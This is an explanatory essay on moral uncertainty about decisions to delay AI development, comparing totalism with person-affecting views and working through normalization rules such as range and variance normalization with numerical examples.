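# Variance normalization and other equal-say rules for weighing totalism against person-affecting ethics in decisions about AI delay

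## The choice between faster and slower AI under moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is right, rather than about the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of a government deciding on a carbon tax. Its members know that the tax would make people poorer now and benefit people later, but they do not know whether to pass it because they are unsure how to weigh future people against present ones. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such choices. Variance normalization is one of the equal-say rules, which rescale moral theories so that two theories a person finds equally credible have equal influence on what she does.

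An equal-say rule makes the most difference where moral theories disagree most about how much is at stake, and totalism and person-affecting ethics are very far apart on how much depends on the pace of AI development.

### Launching sooner or later

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The paper puts the average remaining life expectancy of people now alive at 40 years, which would rise to around 1,400 if AI-driven medicine held everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Some 62 million people die each year, so each year of delay deprives tens of millions of the chance at a much longer life. But the technology might also kill everyone, and more time for safety research might lower that risk.

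Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lost his father to a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still wants companies to improve their models more slowly. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers spent the time on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that this risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them, and so is not fixed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, thinks a year or two is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small requires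 many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also makes a strong case for restraint, while granting that it could delay benefits to people alive today.

Much of this disagreement is about facts, chiefly how much a year of delay would improve safety. But suppose someone knew that waiting one more year would deprive 62 million living people of their chance at a longer life and lower the probability of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. She would still have to decide whether the people who would never be born after an extinction count as a loss. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people who already exist. When he posted the paper on an online forum, he explained that he had also meant to analyse the question from an impersonal perspective,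 in which the aim is to minimize existential risk, but had dropped that part to keep the paper from getting too long.

### Totalism and person-affecting views

Totalism is the view that one outcome is better than another if it has more total well-being, summed over everyone who ever lives. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, call it the Total View and express the value of a population as its average well-being multiplied by its size. On this view, an extra happy life in the year 3000 adds as much value as an equally happy life today.

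A person-affecting view counts only the well-being of people who exist now, or who will exist whatever we choose. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, in a line quoted by Greaves and Ord, "we are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Greaves and Ord consider two precise versions of the view. Presentism counts only people who are alive at the time of a decision or lived before it. Necessitarianism counts only people who exist on every available option, including people born later if the choice does not affect whether they are born. Both versions add up the well-being of the people they count.

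A small invented case separates the three views. Hurrying brings cures soon and a fatal catastrophe some decades later, while waiting avoids the catastrophe.

| | Wait | Hurry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people alive now | 60 each | 70 each |
| 5 children born on either option | 60 each | 30 each |
| 100 later people | 60 each | never born |
| Value on totalism | 6,900 | 850 |
| Value on presentism | 600 | 700 |
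| Value on necessitarianism | 900 | 850 |

A presentist prefers faster AI. A necessitarian slightly prefers slower AI because of five children who will be born either way. A totalist also prefers slower AI, but by 6,050 points, nearly all of which come from the hundred people whose existence depends on the choice.

None of these views deserves full confidence. Totalism implies what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very well-off people there is a better, far larger one in which every life is barely worth living. But impossibility theorems show that any theory avoiding this conclusion has some other implication that most people find hard to accept, such as rankings that run in a circle. Greaves and Ord infer that an honest inquirer has to be uncertain, and they doubt that anyone who knows the state of the debate should assign a probability below about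 one per cent to totalism and its close relatives.

### Maximizing expected choice-worthiness

A person's credence in a theory is her degree of belief in it, a number between 0 and 1. Choice-worthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option, again expressed as a number. The rule of maximizing expected choice-worthiness tells her to multiply the choice-worthiness of an option on each theory by her credence in that theory, add up the products, and take the option with the highest sum:

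expected choice-worthiness of A = Σ (credence in theory *i*) × (choice-worthiness of A on theory *i*)

MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule for cases in which the units of the different theories are comparable. The simplest alternative is to follow whichever theory one finds most likely. Their main objection to it is that what it recommends depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Sophie has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. If she follows the most likely theory, she kills the one. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms and gives each 30 per cent. The theory that forbids killing is now the most likely, so she must refrain, even though both forms of utilitarianism agree about this case.

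One could instead choose the option most likely to be right, however many theories support it, but this rule ignores how much is at stake. Suppose option A is fine and option B slightly wrong under a theory with 51 per cent credence, while A is gravely wrong and B fine under a theory with 49 per cent. A is more likely to be right, but choosing it seems reckless. With invented values of −1 for a slight wrong and −100 for a grave one, the expected choice-worthiness is −49 for A and about −0.5 for B.

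Their positive argument is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. The standard theory of choice under risk weighs each possible outcome by its probability and its size, whether the uncertainty concerns biology or the weather, and MacAskill and colleagues see no reason why uncertainty about morality should call for a different rule. A person can sensibly bet on a mathematical theorem that she has not proved, even though mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, so the analogy need not fail just because moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise either.

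### Why the size of the future dominates on totalism

Once stakes count, the length of the possible future becomes the most important number in the problem. Bostrom explained why in 2003, in an argument about delaying technology in general that began with what is lost by waiting. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and a civilization spread across our supercluster of galaxies could support people around some ten trillion of them. At ten billion people per star, each second of delay forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives, which would seem to give a totalist strong reason to hurry.

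But the same calculation also gives a reason not to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can cause a delay of only years or decades. If the usable future lasts one billion years and its value is spread evenly over time, a ten-year delay loses one part in a hundred million of that value, and extinction loses all of it. On totalism, the delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in a hundred million, and a reduction of one percentage point would justify waiting up to ten million years. Bostrom estimated over ten million years and concluded that a totalist should put reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, before everything else.

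His conclusion for person-affecting views was quite different. Extinction is very bad for people now alive, particularly if they might otherwise have lived for centuries. But they benefit from a long future only if they survive to see it, and some of them die of old age every day. Someone with a person-affecting view therefore has to balance speed against safety, and the right balance depends on how fast safety improves.

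The argument assumes that delay reduces risk. A pause that merely let a more careless developer take the lead could be unjustified even on totalism. If delay does reduce risk, however slightly, the totalist reason for it is millions of times larger than the ten-year horizon would suggest, and any rule that adds up stakes across theories will reflect that. Whether stakes can be added across theories at all is a separate problem.

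### The problem of comparing theories

Adding an option's choice-worthiness on one theory to its choice-worthiness on another requires a common unit, and moral theories do not obviously come with one. A theory of the kind at issue here ranks the options and fixes the ratios between gaps in choice-worthiness, so the gap between A and B might be twice the gap between B and C. Its numbers are otherwise arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Multiplying them all by a positive constant and adding another constant to each does not change the theory.

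Greaves and Ord use two populations to illustrate the problem. They compare totalism with the Average View, on which an outcome's value is the average lifetime well-being of everyone in it.

| Population | Average well-being | Size | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| B | 25 | 16 | 400 |

A person with credence one-half in each theory might compute the advantage of B over A as ½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5, and so choose B. But she could just as well have stated the Average View in units a million times smaller, giving A a value of 50 million and B a value of 25 million. It would still be the same theory, with the same ranking and ratios, but the advantage of B would now be ½ × (−25,000,000) + ½ × 200, or about −12.5 million, and she would choose A. Any multiplier over 8 reverses the result.

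Some philosophers conclude that comparisons between theories are impossible. If they are right, maximizing expected choice-worthiness gives no real guidance when theories disagree, because the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Greaves and Ord describe several ways to resist this conclusion.

The most natural way to compare value between totalism and presentism uses what the theories have in common. Both hold the same view of what makes a life go well, and both hold that improving the life of someone now alive is good. They disagree about which other people count. We can therefore give a unit of well-being for an existing person the same value on both theories, and the other comparisons follow. Helping ten future people is then ten times as valuable on totalism as giving the same help to one present person, and worth nothing on presentism. A different proposal supposes that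 value has a universal scale. There are then many versions of totalism, which rank options identically but differ in how much value they assign to everything, and a person spreads her credence among them. Greaves and Ord also allow for a subjectivist position, on which each person must choose an exchange rate and no rule determines which one.

Equal-say rules belong to the structural approach, which sets the exchange rate between theories using only the pattern of their numbers, not what the theories are about. Its advantage is that it can put theories on one scale even when they have nothing in common.

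### Overpowering

Greaves and Ord prove that when the possible future is large enough, the answer hardly depends on the exchange rate, so long as the rate stays fixed. One theory decides nearly every choice because its stakes are far larger, even when credence in it is low. They call this effect overpowering, and a more common word is swamping.

Their extinction case has two options. Risky gives every present person a slightly better life and adds a small probability *p* that no later generation exists. Safe does neither. Let *G* be the total gain to present people from Risky, *N* the number of future people and *w* their average well-being. On a person-affecting view, Risky is better by *G*, however large *N* is. On totalism, Safe is better by *pNw* − *G*, which grows without limit as *N* grows.

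Now put *a* for the person's credence in totalism, *b* for her credence in the person-affecting view, and *k* for the exchange rate, the number of totalist units that one person-affecting unit is worth. Safe has the higher expected value whenever

*a*(*pNw* − *G*) > *bkG*.

The right-hand side does not contain *N*. So whatever fixed exchange rate she adopts, and however low her credence in totalism, the inequality holds for every future above some size. The expected gap between the options also grows without bound, so even a slight chance of affecting a vast future can be decisive. The proof fails if *k* rises with *N*, so rules that tie the exchange rate to the stakes can avoid this result.

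Greaves and Ord get the same result for a choice about settling other planets, and for simply adding one happy person to a very large population. Besides person-affecting views, totalism also outweighs the Average View and theories on which extra people add less and less value as the population grows, because the case for Risky has an upper limit on those views.

The result has exceptions. Totalism cannot overpower a theory that assigns to every outcome exactly minus its totalist value, though nobody believes such a theory. Critical-level views are a more serious complication. They hold that an added life improves the world only if its well-being exceeds some threshold, and their stakes also grow without limit. Combining them with totalism gives a single compromise threshold. For example, 40 per cent credence in totalism and 10 per cent in a view with threshold α are equivalent to 50 per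 cent in a view with threshold α/5. If future lives are good enough to clear the compromise threshold, the combined view still favours safety. If they are mediocre and the threshold is high, it can favour the opposite choice just as strongly.

### The 99-to-1 calculation

A theorem about very large numbers does not show that the real future is large enough, so Greaves and Ord work through an example. They use the content-based exchange rate, under which a given change in an existing person's life has the same value in both theories. They suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century, each living a hundred years. The present generation can lower the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime well-being.

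Counting in whole lifetimes is easiest, assuming that future lives are as good as present ones and that the present generation also numbers seven billion.

| Step | Calculation | Lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Future people at stake | 10,000 centuries × 7 billion | 70 trillion |
| Expected future lives that Safe preserves | 70 trillion ÷ 100,000 | 700 million |
| Cost of Safe to present people | 7 billion × 0.001 | 7 million |
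| Net advantage of Safe on totalism | 700 million − 7 million | 693 million |
| Advantage of Risky on a person-affecting view | the cost avoided | 7 million |

The margin in favour of Safe on totalism is 693 million, which is 99 times the margin of 7 million in favour of Risky on the person-affecting view. Safe therefore has the higher expected value whenever credence in totalism is more than 1/99 of credence in the person-affecting view. A person who divides all her credence between the two breaks even at exactly 1 per cent for totalism. At 2 per cent, she has to act as a totalist would, although she is 98 per cent sure that totalism is false.

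That threshold is close to the lowest credence in totalism and its relatives that Greaves and Ord consider reasonable. They regard a million years as a conservative estimate, since a typical mammal species lasts one to two million years and the Earth should stay habitable for something like a billion. Because the calculation uses an expected lifespan, even a modest chance of a very long future raises the figure substantially. Space settlement raises it much further. In their example, settlement lowers present people's quality of life by 10 per cent for a century but adds 100,000 planets, each inhabited for 200,000 years by a tenth as many people as Earth, with half the quality of life. The ratio is then a hundred million to one.

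The figure of 99 is sensitive to its inputs. In general, the ratio equals (number of future generations × cut in risk ÷ share of a lifetime given up) − 1. If the same sacrifice cut the risk by only 1 in 10 million, the gains and losses would cancel out under totalism, which then couldn't overpower the person-affecting view. AI delay would also take much more than a thousandth of a lifetime from present people if they stand to lose a life of many centuries. Even then, totalism could still overpower the person-affecting view. A delay that took a tenth of a present-day lifetime from the average living person and lowered extinction risk by 1 in 1,000 would give 99 again, since both inputs would be a hundred times larger.

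Greaves and Ord say it does not seem unreasonable to take these results as a reason to reject the method, and they do not treat them as proof that anyone must follow totalism. A less drastic response is to keep the method but change the exchange rate. The content-based rate lets 70 trillion possible people enter the sum at full weight. A structural rate, which aims to give theories with equal credence an equal say, would make overpowering considerably harder.

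Greaves and Ord report that overpowering can still happen under some structural rules, in a more complex set of circumstances. The result depends on whether one equalizes the range or the variance of the theories' values, and on whether one does so over the options at hand or over a wider set. With variance, it also depends on how much weight each possible option gets. They judge these details "messy and not especially illuminating" and do not calculate how much more difficult overpowering becomes.

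## Rules that put moral theories on one scale

Philosophers and economists have discussed at least six structural rules for setting the exchange rate between theories. The rules differ in which statistic they equalize across theories.

### What a rule fixes

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numbers from a ranking, if the ranking covers gambles and meets some consistency conditions. The worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. If a theory ranks a third option equal to a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the third option gets 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so anyone can restate the theory by replacing each option's choice-worthiness CW with *k* × CW + *c*, where *k* is positive.

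The constant *c* makes no difference when a person combines theories, because it adds the same amount to every option. Doubling a theory's multiplier *k* has the same effect on her choice as doubling her credence in that theory relative to the others.

A normalization rule fixes *k* by dividing each theory's values by a statistic that measures how far apart they lie. The statistic then equals 1 for every theory. If a theory rates all the options equally, the statistic is zero and the division is impossible. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, leave such a theory's values unchanged, since it could not affect the choice.

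### Six statistics

Suppose a government has five policies to choose from. Policy A is the best for people now alive, but humanity dies out after them. The other four prevent extinction, but each is worse than the last for people now alive. Under totalism, the differences among these four are tiny compared with the loss from extinction, so the table gives them all the same score.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
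|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Person-affecting view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the formulas below, *x* and *y* are the values of options, *n* is the number of options, μ is the mean, and abs() is the absolute value. The last column gives the credence in totalism above which policy B has a higher expected value than policy A, for someone who divides all her credence between the two theories.

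| Rule | Statistic | Totalism | Person-affecting view | Credence needed for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | max − min | 10 | 4 | 20% |
| Max-mean | max − μ | 2 | 2 | 9% |
| Mean-min | μ − min | 8 | 2 | 29% |
| Variance | √(Σ(*x* − μ)² / *n*) | 4 | 1.41 | 22% |
| Mean absolute difference | Σ abs(*x* − *y*) / number of pairs | 4 | 2 | 17% |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | Σ abs(*x* − median) / *n* | 2 | 1.2 | 14% |

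The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Multiplying a theory's values by *k* multiplies their variance by *k*², so the rule divides the values by the square root of the variance, called the standard deviation. For totalism the mean is 8. Policy A is 8 below the mean and the other four policies are 2 above it. The squared distances are therefore 64, 4, 4, 4 and 4, which average 16, so the standard deviation is 4. Dividing by 4 reduces the totalist gap between A and B from 10 to 2.5. The person-affecting standard deviation is 1.41, and dividing by it reduces that view's gap from 1 to 0.71. Policy B ranks above A when credence in totalism times 2.5 exceeds credence in the person-affecting view times 0.71, which requires a credence in totalism above 22 per cent.

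If the totalist 10 were 10 trillion, then with a fixed exchange rate totalism would determine the choice at a credence of about one in ten trillion. Under these six rules, the statistic for totalism grows by the same factor as its values, so every threshold in the last column stays the same and Greaves and Ord's proof of overpowering does not apply.

The choice of statistic still matters, since someone with 15 per cent credence in totalism should choose B under max-mean or the median rule but A under the other four. All the thresholds also depend on weighting the five policies equally and ignoring every other decision the government might face.

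### Where the rules came from

Economists met the same problem when they tried to add up the preferences of different people. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individual and social preferences are both consistent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem does not settle how much weight each person gets, as Börgers and Choo (2017) note in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*. The zero-one rule, which is range normalization applied to people, settles it by giving each person's favourite alternative 1 and their least favourite 0 before adding.

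Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, trace the rule to a 1951 book by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who credited it to Abraham Kaplan. Arrow objected that a new alternative can change someone's best or worst outcome, which rescales that person's other preferences and can reverse society's ranking of the existing alternatives. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa added in 1957 that if a rich person and a poor person face small gambles over one dollar, the rule treats the dollar as equally important to both.

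The rule survived these objections. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, weakened the axioms of Arrow's own theory of social choice and proved that only the zero-one rule satisfies the weakened axioms. Economists have continued to derive the rule in new ways, most recently in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026). Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, call the rule's comparison between people a normative judgment, which treats them as if they all had the same capacity for well-being even if they do not. The rule's defenders therefore do not have to believe that everyone's best outcome feels equally good.

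Mean-min comes from an argument against the zero-one rule. Amartya Sen wrote in 1970 that other scales are just as symmetrical, such as one where each person's worst alternative is 0 and the values of all the alternatives add up to 1. With *n* alternatives, the mean on Sen's scale is always 1/*n*, so the distance from the minimum to the mean is the same for everyone.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart applied range normalization to moral theories in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), calling it the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any situation, the principle treats each theory's best available option as equally right and each theory's worst as equally wrong. Lockhart compared this to an election in which every vote counts the same, however strongly the voters feel. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the principle with an example in which credence is divided equally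 between two theories.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 as stated | Theory 2 rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Without rescaling, C has the highest expected choice-worthiness, at 50, against 49.5 for B and 5 for A. After rescaling, B scores 9 and the other two score 5. B is nearly the best option on both theories, but a rule based only on rankings would not take this into account and would produce a three-way tie.

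Andrew Sepielli objected that Lockhart could just as well have equalized the mean and the maximum across theories, which is the max-mean rule. Like Sen, he described a rival rule to show that the choice was arbitrary, not to recommend it. He presented the paper, *Moral Uncertainty and the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories*, at a conference in 2008, five years before it appeared in a journal.

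Variance normalization is more recent. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, credit it to Owen Cotton-Barratt (2013) and William MacAskill (2014), and adapt it for artificial agents that learn by trial and error. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for it at length in their 2020 paper. They also introduce normalizing by the mean absolute difference and by the mean absolute deviation from the median, two rules that follow from slightly different assumptions about equal say.

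### Testing the rules on theories of different shapes

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare how the rules treat four kinds of theory. A Bipolar theory sorts options into two classes, with little difference in value within each class. An Outlier theory puts most options close together in value, with a few far better and a few far worse. A Top-Heavy theory puts most options near the top and rates a few as terrible. A Bottom-Heavy theory puts most options near the bottom and rates a few as wonderful.

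Their comparison uses diagrams, but the same point can be shown numerically with ten invented options, which each theory scores from 0 to 10. The Bipolar theory scores five options at 0 and five at 10. The Outlier theory scores one at 0, one at 10 and eight at 5. The Top-Heavy theory scores one at 0 and nine at 10, and the Bottom-Heavy theory scores nine at 0 and one at 10. The table shows the gap between the best and worst options after normalization. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

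| Rule | Bipolar | Outlier | Top-Heavy | Bottom-Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Mean-min | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Variance | 2 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The Top-Heavy and Bottom-Heavy theories are mirror images, so an even-handed rule should give them equal influence. Max-mean gives the Top-Heavy theory nine times as much, because it divides by the gap between a theory's maximum and its mean, and that gap is small for Top-Heavy. Mean-min favors the Bottom-Heavy theory in the same way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both rules because they see no reason to treat rare disasters differently from rare triumphs.

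Range normalization passes the mirror-image test, but it depends only on a theory's highest and lowest values. An Outlier theory may have nearly all its options bunched in the middle, yet the rule gives it the same range as a Bipolar theory, on which half of all choices are between the highest and lowest values. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case. Sophie has 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 per cent in a bounded form of utilitarianism, on which value can go no higher than ten billion happy lives and no lower than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

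Suppose there are four people in the family, and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. The utilitarian range is then 20 billion lives, and saving four of them covers one five-billionth of it. On the absolutist theory, telling the lie covers the whole range. Weighted by credence, the case against lying is 0.01 and the case for it is about 0.0000000002, so Sophie must tell the truth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that she would have to do so even if her credence in the absolute ban were 0.000001 per cent, which they find incredible.

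Variance normalization helps because it makes the range of a Bipolar theory smaller relative to that of an Outlier theory, but how much it helps Sophie is less clear. If half of all options, by weight, involve lying, then lying and not lying are 2 standard deviations apart on the absolutist theory, which her 1 per cent credence reduces to 0.02. Saving four lives outweighs that only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian values is below about 200 lives. But variance squares distances, so options worth ten billion lives in either direction increase it enormously. Even if nothing else varied, their combined weight would have to be below about 4 in 10 quadrillion for Sophie to be able to lie. The median rule doesn't square distances, so under it she could lie if their weight were below about 2 in 100 million. The case is therefore good evidence against range normalization but rather weak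 evidence for variance normalization, unless there is also a reason to give extreme options almost no weight.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not claim that such cases settle the matter. They think variance normalization and the two rules based on absolute distances all do better than the older proposals. They have no clear intuition about which of the three is best.

### Armstrong's tests

Stuart Armstrong worked on these rules with the same three philosophers but reached a different verdict. In his forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), he reports that they found no rule clearly superior in every way, and that range normalization, which he calls the dumbest of them, has surprisingly good formal properties. He prefers max-mean, which measures the distance between the result of acting at random and the best result an agent can achieve, because he thinks of an agent's job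 as getting from one to the other. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (Armstrong, 2019), he describes the range as the most utility someone would give up to stop a nemesis from making all her decisions.

One of Armstrong's tests is to add a duplicate of an existing option. Suppose the government lists policy A twice in the table of five policies. The extra entry changes the mean and the spread, so the credence needed for B under variance normalization rises from 22 to 24 per cent. Under range normalization it stays at 20 per cent, because a duplicate cannot change the best or the worst value. Range normalization is the only rule Armstrong considers that passes this test, though he does not consider the median rule.

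Another test is whether irrelevant information changes a theory's weight. Armstrong's options are whole plans, which specify what to do in every situation that might arise. Suppose an agent will learn before acting whether a distant star is slightly redder or bluer than expected, and the colour doesn't matter under any theory. Plans can now do one thing if the star is redder and another if it is bluer. The value of a plan is an average over the two cases, and an average of two independent choices varies less than a single choice. If the colours are equally likely, the variance halves. A theory with its stakes in situations that split like this gets a larger multiplier than a theory with its stakes elsewhere, though nothing morally relevant has changed. Range, max-mean and mean-min avoid the problem because the split leaves the best, worst and average values unchanged. Armstrong considers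 it a big worry for variance and the mean absolute difference, since a person can always describe the world in more irrelevant detail.

### The shapes of totalism and a person-affecting view

The spread of scores under totalism or a person-affecting view depends on which options are compared. If the options differ mainly in whether humanity survives, totalism is close to Bipolar, with scores clustered at the top and bottom. A person-affecting view might spread the same options evenly, according to how bad each is for people now alive. Range normalization then gives survival as much weight as the whole difference between the best and worst options for present people.

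Under variance normalization, the comparison depends on what share of the options end in extinction. With many evenly graded options, the best and the worst are about 3.5 standard deviations apart on the person-affecting view. On totalism, survival and extinction are 2 standard deviations apart if half the options end in extinction, and 10 if only 1 per cent do. Compared with range normalization, variance normalization therefore gives more weight to the person-affecting view when between about 9 and 91 per cent of the options end in extinction, and more weight to totalism when the share is outside that range.

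When few options lead to extinction, most options lie near the top of totalism's scale, which makes totalism Top-Heavy. A person-affecting view can easily be Bottom-Heavy. On Bostrom's figures, the average person now alive would lose 40 years of life by dying immediately and gain about 1,360 from the best medicine that AI might bring. If only a few options deliver that medicine, most options lie near the bottom of the person-affecting scale. Max-mean then favours totalism and mean-min favours the person-affecting view, which is a good reason to trust neither rule here.

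Space settlement gives totalism a long upper tail as well. In Greaves and Ord's settlement example, the settled planets hold the equivalent of 70 quadrillion lives at present quality, a thousand times the 70 trillion that Greaves and Ord expect on Earth alone. Once settlement is one of the options, range normalization reduces the gap between extinction and a million more years on Earth to about a thousandth of the totalist scale. Discovering that a much larger future is possible would therefore make totalism less influential in decisions that affect only the smaller future. Variance normalization can have the same effect, but the size of the effect depends on the weight given to settlement. At a weight of one in a million, and if the other options vary little, the gap is still about one standard deviation.

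If there is no limit to how many people could ever live, totalism has no best option, so neither range normalization nor max-mean can give it a scale. Fleurbaey and Zuber raise the same difficulty for the zero-one rule in economics, where there is no highest possible level of consumption. MacAskill and colleagues list as an advantage of variance normalization that it can handle many unbounded theories, but this requires the weight given to futures to fall fast enough with their size for the variance to be finite.

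## The arguments that equal variance means equal say

Sen and Sepielli objected to range normalization on the ground that nothing singles out one statistic as the fair one to equalize. The objection applies equally to variance normalization. In the five-policy example, the credence in totalism needed to choose B over A varied from 9 to 29 per cent depending on the statistic, so an arbitrary choice of statistic can make the choice of policy arbitrary too.

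Several rules can be described as giving an "equal say", so the phrase alone doesn't settle which one to use. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) defends a scale on which each voter spreads one unit of utility over the alternatives, which is like giving everyone one vote and an equal say. If the worst alternative also gets 0, this is Sen's scale. Armstrong, in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, similarly explains the appeal of max-mean by saying that it gives each set of values an equal opportunity to move the outcome away from what a random policy would produce.

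Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply to Sen and Sepielli in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They admit that the idea of equal say is vague and try to make it exact. They define a theory's say as how far it can influence the choice between options at a given credence. They use totalism and the Average View to show how theories can end up with unequal say. Totalism settles almost every real decision if we assume that the two theories agree about worlds with one person, and the Average View does if we assume that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people. Both assumptions are partisan, so they offer two ways to measure say in order to find a neutral one.

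### Distance from indifference

A theory that rates all options equally has no say. Dividing another theory's values by larger and larger numbers brings it closer to indifference, until it no longer affects any decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore measure a theory's say by how far its values are from the nearest indifferent theory. They compare this to a budget, where every theory starts out indifferent with the same credit and uses some of it with each move away from indifference.

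With two options, each theory can be plotted as a point (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the value it assigns to option A and *y* is the value it assigns to option B. Theories that are indifferent between A and B lie on the diagonal *x* = *y*. The shortest distance from a point to the diagonal is abs(*x* − *y*)/√2. The table applies this formula to the paper's three sample theories.

| | A | B | Distance to diagonal | Standard deviation | A rescaled | B rescaled |
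|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | −4 | 1 | 3.54 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| T2 | 3 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| T3 | 4 | 1 | 2.12 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Rescaling slides each point straight towards or away from the diagonal until all three are equally far from it. The gap between A and B is then 2 on every theory. All six rules equalize the gaps when there are only two options, so we need at least three options to tell the rules apart.

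The link to the standard deviation holds for any number of options. Suppose a theory gives *n* options values *x* with mean μ. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from this theory to one that rates every option at *a* is

Σ(*x* − *a*)² = Σ(*x* − μ)² + *n*(μ − *a*)².

There is no cross term because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Only the last term depends on *a*, and it is zero when *a* = μ. The nearest indifferent theory therefore rates every option at the mean. A theory's distance from it is √Σ(*x* − μ)², which is √*n* times the standard deviation. Two theories that rate the same *n* options are therefore equally far from indifference exactly when their variances are equal.

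The paper's appendix leaves out the √*n* and says that the distance equals the standard deviation. This makes no difference within one decision, but it can matter across decisions with different numbers of options. Suppose a person is equally likely to face a decision with two options or one with eight. Theory X has a standard deviation of 2 in the small decision and 1 in the large one, and theory Y has the reverse. Both theories have an average variance of 2.5. But the average squared distance from indifference is 8 for X and 17 for Y, because the larger decision counts four times as much. Averaging the squared differences instead of adding them removes the discrepancy. That seems sensible, but it is a further choice about how to measure distance.

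### Other ways to measure distance

A taxi in a city with a grid of streets travels the sum of the distances along the two axes. If we measure a theory's distance from indifference in this way, we minimize Σ abs(*x* − *a*) by setting *a* to the median. Equal say then means that each theory has the same mean absolute deviation from its median.

Distance could also be the largest difference on any single axis. That distance is smallest when *a* is halfway between the best and worst values, where it equals half the range. So the argument also supports range normalization, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject because of what it implies for Sophie and the murderer. The table shows what the three distances imply for the five policies.

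| Distance | Nearest indifferent theory | Totalism | Person-affecting view | Credence in totalism needed for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City-block | All options at the median | 10 | 6 | 14% |
| Straight-line | All options at the mean | 8.94 | 3.16 | 22% |
| Largest difference | All options at the midpoint | 5 | 2 | 20% |

These belong to a family of distances, each calculated by raising every difference to some power, adding the results and taking the corresponding root. The power is 1 for city-block distance and 2 for straight-line distance, and the largest difference is the limit as the power grows. For the five policies, the credence needed stays between 14 and 23 per cent across the whole family.

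But other examples are far more sensitive to how distance is measured. Suppose there are a hundred policies and only one leads to extinction. That policy is the best for people now alive, and the other 99 get worse for them in equal steps. Ranking the worst of those 99 above extinction takes 4 per cent credence in totalism with city-block distance, 25 per cent with straight-line distance and 50 per cent with the largest difference.

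The distances differ so much because each sets a different trade-off between how strongly a theory distinguishes options and how many options it distinguishes. Suppose one theory rates one option in a hundred 10 points below the rest, and a second rates half the options 1 point above average and half 1 point below. Straight-line distance gives the two theories about the same say. City-block distance gives the second theory ten times as much say as the first, while the largest difference gives the first theory five times as much as the second. It is hard to see how we could work out which distance is right from the idea of equal say alone.

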